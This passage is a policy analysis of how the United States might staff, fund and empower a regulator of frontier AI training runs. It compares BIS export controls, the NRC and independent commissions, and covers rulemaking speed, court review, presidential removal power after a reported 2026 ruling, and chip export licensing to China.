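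### How long a new regulator would take to start

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a rough guide to how long it takes to start an American regulator from scratch. President Obama signed the law creating it in July 2010. It opened a year later, with many employees from older agencies, and announced its first enforcement action in July 2012. If an AI regulator took the same two years and training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest training runs would use sixteen times as much compute by its first enforcement action.

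Adding an office to BIS would not necessarily be faster. The bureau's office for communications and vehicle technology joined its structure in fiscal 2022, received most of its positions in 2023 and issued its final rule on connected vehicles in January 2025. Bloomberg then reported that about half of a group of roughly 85 people there had left or been forced out after the change of administration. BIS can build a new technical office, but it took about three years to produce that rule, and much of the expertise was gone soon afterwards. (A separate agency might lose its staff the same way.)

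The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, hired quickly. Britain set up its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023 with £100 million, and recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. In June 2024 Anthropic gave the institute a model to test before release. The institute later grew to more than 100 technical staff with a budget of about £66 million a year. Its job was easier than a licensing body's would be, since it relied on developers' cooperation and did not have to write binding rules or defend refusals in court. Still, it shows that a government can assemble a competent testing team in about a year if it has money and freedom to hire.

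Pay is the usual objection. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, while Thomas's benchmark for an AI engineer is $1 million. The request for 38 BIS engineers works out at about $308,000 each, which has to cover salary, benefits and overheads. Congress has let some financial regulators, including the SEC, set their own higher pay scales, and could do the same here. The British institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000, roughly the top of the American scale, so some good researchers will evidently accept much less than a laboratory would pay them, perhaps for access to unreleased models or because they care about the work. A regulator would have more trouble keeping people for ten years on those terms.

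Shares in AI developers can be a bigger obstacle to hiring than salary. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their financial interests, so a researcher with stock in a developer would have to sell it or stay away from that developer's cases. Selling can be difficult while the company is private. The statute could give new employees a fixed period to sell and have them work on other companies' models in the meantime. It should also let the regulator hire without the full competitive process and appoint specialists for a few years at a time. Some specialists would need security clearances, which could delay their start.

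The regulator would not need a large staff if a high threshold limited its reviews to frontier training runs. If ten developers each carried out two such runs a year, which is on the high side of Belfield's 2024 estimate, and each review occupied eight specialists for three months, the reviews would take 40 person-years annually. If testing finished models, inspecting sites and handling appeals took another 120, the regulator would need 160 people. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $160 million a year, less than the budget increase BIS is seeking for 2027. ControlAI's proposed licence for any site with about 100 chips would bring in far more applicants, and the regulator would then need a large licensing staff like the one at BIS.

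The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is much bigger than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It had roughly 2,800 employees in 2024 and a budget of a little under $1 billion, because it supervises more than 90 power reactors and thousands of users of radioactive material. By law, it must recover most of that budget from the companies it regulates, partly by charging them about $300 for each hour of review. BIS cannot charge for licence applications because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbids it.

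Fees would be affordable for AI developers. If ten companies shared the $160 million equally, each would pay $16 million, less than the cost of running the 120,000-chip site for three days at $2 per chip-hour. But an AI regulator that depended on ten companies would lose a tenth of its income if one stopped training frontier models, whereas the NRC collects from many licensees. Fees also could not fund the first year or two, when there would be no licences to charge for. Congress would have to appropriate the start-up money, and if a stopgap spending bill was funding the government at the time, that bill would need an exception for the new agency.

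### Whether to put the experts in one agency

Support for a larger BIS is broad. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 2025 that the licensing unit was too small for its workload. In an April 2026 letter to the appropriations committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to fund the full $450 million, pointing to billions of dollars' worth of AI chips smuggled into China. It also wants a safety regulator for developers, so it evidently does not see such a regulator as an alternative to a larger BIS. Both organisations want better export controls, and the workload they describe is a reason to expand BIS for its existing job. That workload also leaves BIS little capacity to take on another job.

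The best argument for giving BIS the safety work as well is that few people in the United States understand both chips and frontier training, and two agencies would compete to hire them. A developer might also have to explain the same cluster to two sets of engineers. These are serious drawbacks, but the agencies would compete mostly for engineers who can tell what a given set of chips can do. BIS has little use for someone who designs tests for deception, and a safety regulator would not need hundreds of agents trained to investigate smuggling. BIS wants only 38 more specialised engineers, and the two agencies could share some of them by agreement.

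Dividing the model experts would do more damage, because a team of 40 can include people who know biology, hacking, model training and security, while two teams of 20 would probably each lack some of that expertise. The experts should therefore work in one place, and BIS is a poor choice. It has no plan for its existing workforce, its leaders are spending most of the new money on investigators, and it would have to recruit the model experts from outside. Moving an existing group of government testers into the regulator would save more time than any choice of department. The NRC opened about three months after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it took over the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission.

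BIS already has contacts and investigators, so it could probably start collecting reports on domestic clusters for a chip registry sooner than a new agency could. Congress could give BIS that task first and let the safety regulator take over judging training runs once it has enough qualified staff.

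## How fast each kind of agency can make and change rules

BIS can bring a chip rule into force on the day it publishes the text, and sometimes a few days before. A civilian regulator usually needs more than a year. The difference comes mostly from the statute behind the rule, so BIS would lose much of its speed if Congress had it supervise training runs in the United States under an ordinary law. A new safety regulator could be nearly as fast as BIS if Congress wrote its statute to allow fast rulemaking.

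### The two procedures

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency drafts a rule and, if it is important enough, sends it to the White House budget office, which normally has up to 90 days to review it. Then the agency publishes the draft and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It has to consider them all and answer the significant ones. The White House may spend another 90 days on the final text, and a major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. With two full reviews and a 60-day comment period, that makes

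$$90 + 60 + 90 + 60 = 300\ \text{days},$$

before counting the time the agency needs to write the draft and answer the comments.

ECRA frees BIS from nearly all of this. Its section in the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls from the 1946 Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and court review. Two exceptions preserve hearings for companies that face civil penalties. Before BIS amends its regulations, the president must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress and explain the change, but the committees cannot block it.

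The Bureau of Industry and Security often asks for comments anyway, after a rule has taken effect. Lawyers call this kind of rule an interim final rule. One of the bureau's, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but those claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a clothing maker challenged its place on the Entity List, the bureau's export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that ECRA ruled out ordinary review. It asked only whether Commerce had clearly violated the statute and refused to suspend the listing.

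| Step | BIS under ECRA | Civilian regulator under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | BIS, usually with Defense, State and Energy | The regulator's own staff |
| White House review | Usually once | Usually twice |
| Notice to Congress | Two committees, in advance | Both chambers, before the rule takes effect |
| Public comment | Optional, often after the rule takes effect | Required before the final rule, with few exceptions |
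| Answers to comments | No legal duty | Required for significant comments |
| Taking effect | On publication or earlier | 30 days after publication, 60 for a major rule |
| Court review | Constitutional claims and plain excess of power | Powers, procedure, evidence and reasoning |

### How long real compute rules took

For comparison, the last row of this table shows a rule by which the Federal Aviation Administration rewrote its licences for rocket launches.

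| Rule | Made public | In force | Days | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls on China | 7 October 2022 | In stages until 21 October 2022 | 14 | BIS tightened them a year later |
| Revised chip controls | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 | BIS corrected errors in April 2024 |
| AI diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | At once, but most duties from 15 May 2025 | 122 | BIS abandoned it on 13 May 2025 |
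| Rented chips abroad | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4 | Comments stay open until January 2027 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | 29 January 2024 | Never | – | Apparently no final rule |
| Reports on training runs and clusters | 9 September 2024 | Never | – | President Trump revoked the underlying order |
| Rocket-launch licences | 15 April 2019 | 10 March 2021 | 695 | Replaced several older sets of launch rules |

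The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule tried to control how many advanced chips each part of the world could have. It required a licence for exports of advanced chips to every country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would by default refuse licences to export those weights, except to 18 friendly countries and territories. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

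The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026 through a new rule on chips rented in overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Companies had four days to read the rule, which runs to 132 pages according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Shipments already on their way got 30 days to arrive under the old terms. Data centres already renting a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Renting for recommender systems, such as those of online shops, needs no licence. Commerce can also add countries to its list of five high-risk destinations after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, two months after the rule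 took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS also wrote both proposals that failed. The first began with an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department took 1,105 days, publishing its proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposal would also have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) noted that it imposed no immediate duties. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

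The second proposal would have turned the Biden administration's reporting duty for large training runs and clusters into a permanent rule with quarterly filings. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that it was based on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act. BIS took comments for 30 days, until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order 101 days after comments closed. The statute remained in force, but BIS was no longer under instruction to write the rule and does not seem to have taken it further.

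The comment procedure contributed little to either failure. BIS spent three years drafting the cloud proposal and then took comments for 91 days. Comments on the reporting rule took only 30 days, and BIS might have been able to postpone even those. That rule fell under the Defense Production Act, which has its own rulemaking clause. *Public participation in rulemaking*, as the clause is titled in the U.S. Code, requires at least 30 days of comment but lets an official skip this step for a temporary rule in urgent circumstances. BIS could probably have had a temporary rule in force by the autumn of 2024 if it had been willing to declare an urgent need. Commerce was already collecting reports under the executive order, which may be why it saw no need to hurry.

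Licensing agencies can take much longer to write their rules. In January 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules that would suit new reactor designs, because the existing ones assumed large water-cooled plants. The NRC published its proposal, known as Part 53, 2,117 days later, on 31 October 2024. It still had to take comments and write the final text. Its staff had finished a draft in March 2023, but the commissioners took a year to vote on it. Congress had given the NRC until the end of 2027, so this case is a poor guide to how fast a licensing agency could move under pressure. It does show that a long technical rule can be delayed when several commissioners have to agree on it.

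The rocket-launch rule is a fairer comparison, since the Trump administration wanted it quickly. It took effect 695 days after it was proposed. With training compute doubling every six months, the largest runs would grow about fourteenfold in that time. A threshold set just below the largest run at the time of the proposal would by then cover many developers the regulator did not intend to supervise.

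### What speed costs

BIS can issue a rule overnight, but it can also withdraw one easily. On 30 September 2025 it extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. On 10 November, 41 days later, it suspended that rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Two months after that, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of certain advanced chips to China and began considering each application on its merits (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

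A civilian regulator takes longer to repeal a rule because it has to propose the repeal, take comments and justify the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not explained it adequately. An AI developer that dislikes a safety rule might therefore prefer the fast procedure, since a friendly administration could remove the rule as quickly as it was made.

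Mistakes also take effect immediately. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Updates Rules on Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reports that the revised chip controls of October 2023 contained what BIS later called "inadvertent errors", including in passages on licence exceptions and the classification of chipmaking equipment. The errors had been in force for 139 days when BIS published corrections on 4 April 2024. A comment period before the rule took effect would probably have caught some of the errors.

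A phrase in the same rule caused a more serious problem. The rule forbade exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies assumed that this did not cover renting, because BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said that the 2023 phrase had always covered some rentals, including any in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS told companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

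Either BIS is right and companies spent three years breaking a rule it had not explained to them, or it is wrong and is punishing conduct that was legal. Under the ordinary procedure, somebody would almost certainly have asked in 2023 whether "for an entity" included renting, and BIS would have had to answer.

In comments on the 2024 cloud proposal, the i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a covered cloud service had no coherent scope. It also argued that BIS misunderstood which companies can obtain information about customers. The group had an interest in a narrower rule, but a company that rents servers to a reseller may not know who the final customer is, and a rule that doesn't account for this will produce false or empty reports. The November 2026 rule also leaves basic terms unclear. WilmerHale points out that it doesn't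 define "remote access" or say exactly what "significant" computing power means for data centres that already have Chinese customers.

Companies would also find it harder to challenge BIS's authority. BIS issued the November 2026 rule even though Congress had never passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had supported. A company suing a civilian regulator could use this history to argue that the rule lacked a legal basis, and a judge would decide the question independently. A company suing BIS would have to show a plain violation of ECRA.

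A letter takes less effort than even an interim rule. BIS wrote to Nvidia in August 2022 to require a licence for its best chips, six weeks before the first public controls. In October 2023 it told the company to follow parts of the revised controls 25 days early. The public learned about both letters only because Nvidia had to inform its shareholders. The November 2026 rule adds a further power to send such letters. BIS had also used this method against Anthropic that June. Letters are useful when an announcement would set off a rush of shipments, but other companies can't learn from them what the law requires.

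### When BIS could have acted and did not

In November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, Nvidia announced a slower version of its A100 chip for China. The new chip complied because it exchanged data with other chips at a speed below the limit. BIS could have changed the limit the next day without asking for public comment, but it didn't announce a change until 17 October 2023, 375 days after the original rule.

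Replacing the diffusion rule took even longer. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, and its replacement arrived eighteen months later. The National Law Review's lawyers described BIS as having discarded a working rule before it had a new one. BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country went to other departments for review on 26 February 2026. Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an administration official told reporters any discussions had been preliminary.

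Additions to the Entity List need no public comment either. Yet by July 2026 BIS had added nobody since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. In October 2025 four committee chairmen had asked the bureau in a letter to act on chipmaking equipment and undersea cables under its separate powers over communications technology. At the July hearing Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, pressed Kessler on why BIS had not acted on that request. Another Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement, and Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". On 23 November BIS blacklisted the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms. Lau and colleagues report that BIS agents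 had spent months investigating Megaspeed before Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025.

Some of these delays may have been good policy. The March draft might have been a bad rule, and the administration was in trade talks with China for much of this period. But the delays weaken the claim that AI safety needs an agency with export-control powers because such an agency acts quickly. In each case the legal procedure took almost no time, and BIS was waiting for its leaders, other departments or the White House to decide what they wanted.

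### How Congress could make a safety regulator faster

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the limits on agency rulemaking the largest legal obstacle to licensing AI models. The simplest remedy would be to copy ECRA's exemption from those limits into the new statute. The regulator could then make rules as fast as BIS, but its rules would be as easy to abandon as BIS's, and companies would have little recourse against a rule that could close down their main business. Courts would also be more suspicious of such an exemption in a law about American companies operating in the United States than in an export law.

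The Defense Production Act offers a better model. It exempts regulations from the rulemaking procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 but keeps that law's provisions on court review. With a similar clause, a safety regulator could issue an interim rule that took effect on publication and then take comments for 60 days. The rule would expire after a year unless the regulator had issued a final version. Courts could still strike it down if it was unreasonable or went beyond the statute.

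Without such a clause, the regulator would have to rely on the 1946 Act's exception for "good cause", which courts interpret narrowly. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Washington appeals court rejected an interim rule because the communications regulator had offered too little evidence for its claim that a fund was about to run out of money. An AI regulator that skipped comments because "AI is moving fast" would probably lose for the same reason. It would need specific evidence, such as a test result showing that a technique already in use gets around a safeguard.

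Two Supreme Court decisions from 13 January 2022 show that a rule made quickly can survive in court if it fits the statute. The workplace safety agency had required vaccination or weekly testing at large companies, using its power to issue emergency standards that take effect immediately and last about six months. The Court blocked the rule after 69 days because it thought Congress had given the agency power over dangers at work, while COVID-19 was a danger everywhere. It allowed an interim rule that required vaccination of staff at hospitals and other facilities taking federal health money. Both rules had skipped prior public comment, but the statute behind the second plainly let the health secretary set conditions to protect patients. Emergency rules made under a law that refers only to "AI risks" would be vulnerable to the same kind of ruling as the workplace rule, so the law should say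 that they can cover training runs, clusters and the internal use of models.

Deadlines are a weaker device. The cloud proposal was about two and a half years late, and the department faced no consequences. A deadline in a statute has more force than one in an executive order because a court can order the agency to act, but the lawsuit takes time and the judge often just sets a new date. Congress used a stronger version in 1984, when it banned the dumping of certain hazardous wastes on land from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency issued treatment standards first. For AI, the statute could require every developer to give 30 days' notice of a training run above 10^26 FLOP if the regulator had no rules in force after a year. Courts could not set this duty aside for a faulty procedure, since it would come from Congress itself. Such duties should be modest, because the companies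 subject to them did not cause the regulator's delay.

Thresholds are the part of the law most likely to go out of date, and the regulator should be able to change them by a short published order. The 2024 cloud proposal is a precedent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretary of Commerce would have decided which models it covered and published the list. Opponents would argue that Congress cannot hand over so much of its legislative power, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The law in that case lets the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld it because Congress had said what the attorney general must consider.

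A compute threshold could work the same way. Congress might let the regulator move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, based on test results and progress in algorithms, with 30 days' notice. At the 120,000-chip site, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 24 days, so a developer could finish one after hearing of a lower threshold but before it applied. An order lowering the threshold should therefore also cover runs in progress when it takes effect and models from runs completed during the notice period.

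Some people propose avoiding the problem by leaving the details to an industry-funded body. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that such a body could update its tests as the technology changes, while a federal supervisor would approve anything binding. The SEC normally has 45 days to act on a proposed FINRA rule, and a contested one can take about eight months, which is still quicker than the launch rule. But serious penalties would be slower, because in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington objected to FINRA expelling a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An industry body that wanted to block a model's release would probably have to wait for the supervisor too. Hoefer also proposes that a mandatory scheme expire after five years, so that Congress would have to judge whether it worked.

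Emergency powers need an expiry date, but officials can keep renewing them. When the previous export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, for example, the president kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency, and presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. The AI statute should therefore limit how many times the regulator can renew its emergency powers before it must issue an ordinary rule or go to a judge.

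If an order lapses after 72 hours, a court may dismiss the company's challenge because there is nothing left to decide. Judges make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a ruling, but the company has to show that it could face the same order again. Congress could give the company a right to a decision after the order has lapsed. The regulator would then find out whether its reasons were good enough, and other developers would know what to expect.

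A president can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, as the Trump administration did when it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. A president could do the same to a safety rule that had gone through every step of the ordinary procedure. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, but it made an exception for statutes that specify when the agency must act. Congress could use that exception by requiring the regulator to open an investigation whenever a developer starts a covered run without notice.

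## Independence from the president and from industry

Besides declining to enforce a safety rule he dislikes, a president may be able to dismiss the officials in charge of it. For ninety years Congress could guard against such dismissals by giving a task to an independent commission. Since June 2026 it almost certainly can't, at least when the commission issues licences and imposes penalties. This weakens one of the main reasons for giving compute oversight to a new body instead of BIS, whose leaders the president has always been able to dismiss at will.

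### How commissions were independent

Proposals for an independent regulator usually modeled it on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair business practices. The FTC has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

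Long terms slowed political change. If five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, a president fills about three seats in four years, and so needs most of a presidential term to replace a majority. Change often came faster because the chair customarily resigns when a new president takes office. Party balance meant that some commissioners from the other party took part in decisions and could publish their objections. Neither feature is worth much without removal protection, because a president who can dismiss anyone can cut every term short and remove all the commissioners from the other party.

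### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 decision upholding the law that lets a president remove FTC commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

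Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person. The president can't do all the work himself, Roberts argued, so his subordinates exercise that power for him, and he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts relied on a debate in the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court had let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

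In 1935 the justices avoided the *Myers* rule by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues for penalties in court, and that all of this is executive power. After his opinion, *Humphrey's Executor* protects only an agency that exercises no executive power. Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work. The Court left open whether the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court can be protected from removal.

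Roberts also doubted that independence had ever produced neutral government by experts. He argued that an agency shielded from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress, and that voters can't tell whom to blame when it fails.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent emphasised that the Constitution doesn't mention a general power of removal, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had been building such commissions since 1887. She named the NRC among the agencies that would probably lose their independence. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared her concern that Congress had given the commissions enormous powers, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them, and that those powers now belong in effect to the president. He can use several agencies against the same company, and Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back.

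Gorsuch's examples were broadcasting and finance, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how a president could put similar pressure on AI developers. The company was already fighting the Defense Department's supply-chain designation in court when the Commerce Department sent its export-control letter. A licensing commission under the president's control would add a third and stronger means of pressure, because a developer could not train models at all without a licence.

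### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a ruling on the government's request for a stay, five of the nine justices let her remain in office while she challenges the dismissal.

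Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interprets the decision as holding that the governors' protection is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) considers the constitutional question unresolved. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the majority also declined to define "cause" fully, so a president could try again on other grounds.

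The exception rests on the precedent of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses chartered and which influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. Sotomayor asked why the exception should cover only monetary policy, since people also need to trust that politics doesn't decide whether a reactor is safe. A lawyer for an AI commission could make the same argument, but it would probably fail because no founding-era body licensed dangerous machines with similar independence from the president.

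### What a president could do to an AI commission

ControlAI's proposed commission would write licensing rules, decide applications and order shutdowns. A court would readily classify these as executive powers. It would then probably strike out the limits on the president's power to remove commissioners and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court has usually done with such clauses. That would give the president control over licensing, which Congress had tried to prevent.

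If a five-member commission votes three to two against a training licence for the 120,000-chip site, the president could dismiss the three who voted against it. If two members are a quorum, they can grant the licence the next day. If the quorum is three, the commission can't act until the Senate confirms a new member, and the outcome depends on what the statute provides when the commission doesn't act. The refusal stands if nobody may train without a licence, but the run goes ahead if applications count as approved after 60 days. A commission could easily lose its quorum this way, as the National Labor Relations Board did for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

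Congress should therefore provide that the regulator's silence never counts as approval. A hostile administration could then block every developer by leaving seats empty, so applicants should also be able to ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date. Congress could also make some powers lapse if a court strikes down the removal protection, but that would give any developer that wanted to escape licensing a reason to challenge the protection in court.

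Presidential control had grown before the ruling. In February 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14215 required independent agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law, and to send their significant rules to the White House budget office for review. They had previously been exempt from this review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that a licensing body for training runs would most resemble. Hanson said he had been given no cause.

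None of this changed BIS much, because the president could already dismiss both the under secretary who heads it and the Secretary of Commerce above him for any reason. Commissioners used to have more protection from dismissal, but they now have little more than the leaders of BIS do.

### Protections that may survive

Congress can still make interference slower, more visible or more expensive. The table lists the main ways to do so.

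| Protection | What it helps prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expert qualifications for the post | Replacing a dismissed official with someone who knows nothing about AI | The dismissal itself, or a long vacancy |
| Funding from fees | Cutting off the regulator's money through the annual budget | A hostile head who declines to collect or spend it |
| Published reasons | Secret favours and unexplained refusals | A bad decision with a plausible explanation |
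| Reports to Congress | Hiding decisions from legislators | Late reports, or a majority that ignores them |
| Court review | Decisions without evidence or beyond the statute | Lenient decisions that nobody can challenge |
| Inspector general | Concealment of misconduct inside the agency | Dismissal of the inspector general |
| Technical board without executive power | Suppression of test results | A licence granted despite bad results |

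Required qualifications work only if they also apply to acting officials, whom presidents often use to fill vacancies. An acting head can also undermine fee funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than annual appropriations, but in February 2025 its acting head told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next instalment.

Inspectors general audit agencies from within. The law lets the president dismiss them if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general.

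Published reasons and court review are stronger, because a judge can reverse the decision itself. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation looked contrived. An AI regulator that refused a licence to a company out of favour with the White House would face the same test. Courts are less able to protect the public from a president who is too friendly to developers. A developer can sue if it is refused a licence, but a member of the public who fears a dangerous model can rarely show the concrete personal injury that federal courts require, so nobody may be able to challenge a licence that the regulator should have refused.

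A separate technical board could help with independence. It would test models and publish the results but would have no power to license or penalise anyone, so what remains of *Humphrey's Executor* could still allow Congress to protect its members from dismissal by the president. Congress would be wise to place the board in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. The board would be less secure in the executive branch. Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can't fine anyone.

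The statute could then bar the regulator from granting a licence until it had published an answer to the board's findings. The president could still get the licence granted, but everybody would know that the testers had objected. For this to work, developers would have to give the board access to their models. An executive agency might have to enforce that duty, because a board with power to punish would lose its claim to protection.

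The regulator's examiners would be more exposed to dismissal than they would have been a few years ago. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule removed the ordinary civil-service protection against dismissal from tens of thousands of government posts, in independent agencies as well as departments. Congress could state in the statute that examiners don't hold policymaking posts, which would make it harder to reclassify them.

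### Whether a private body escapes the problem

Thomas says his self-regulatory organisation could recover some of this independence. Its board would be private, so the president could not remove its members. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The government supervisor would be as political as any other agency, so Thomas thinks formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervisor over another.

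This works only if the board remains legally private. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a nonprofit corporation that inspects accounting firms. Congress had declared that it was not a government agency, but the SEC appointed its members, so the Supreme Court treated them as government officers and struck down the limits on the SEC's power to dismiss them. Courts would probably treat an AI board the same way if the supervisor appointed its members. Thomas's plan is safer because the sitting board would elect new members and the supervisor would have only a veto. However, Congress might have to name the first independent members or set up a committee to choose them, and challengers would examine that step closely.

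Congress may not give government power to a truly private body unless an agency stays in charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates how much money is needed, because the company only advised and the communications regulator made the final decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the court applied the same principle when it barred FINRA from expelling a member before SEC review, but it let the rest of the disciplinary case continue.

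Horse racing shows how much control the government may need over a private regulator. Congress set up a private authority to write the sport's safety rules, and the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute. An appeals court held in 2022 that this was too little supervision. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself. The president now controls the FTC, so he also has some control over the sport's safety rules.

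An AI organisation that wanted to block a model would have to give its supervisor a real opportunity to overrule the decision. A president who wanted the model released could install a supervisor who would overrule the block, and could also have the supervisor reject strict rules or refuse to approve the budget. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to certain subjects, require reasons and let the organisation go to court. The president then couldn't quietly replace the people who write and apply the rules, and would have to overrule them on the record. This is a small advantage over an ordinary agency, but the organisation's members would be the companies it regulates.

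### Pressure over chip licences

In December 2025 Trump announced on his social network that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the announcement followed months of debate inside the administration. Lau and colleagues write that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for the decision. The government was to receive 25% of the sales' value, which gives it a financial interest in approving them.

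Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that BIS then approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese buyers by May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The approved chips would fill seven sites of 120,000 chips each. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of them, or 31%.

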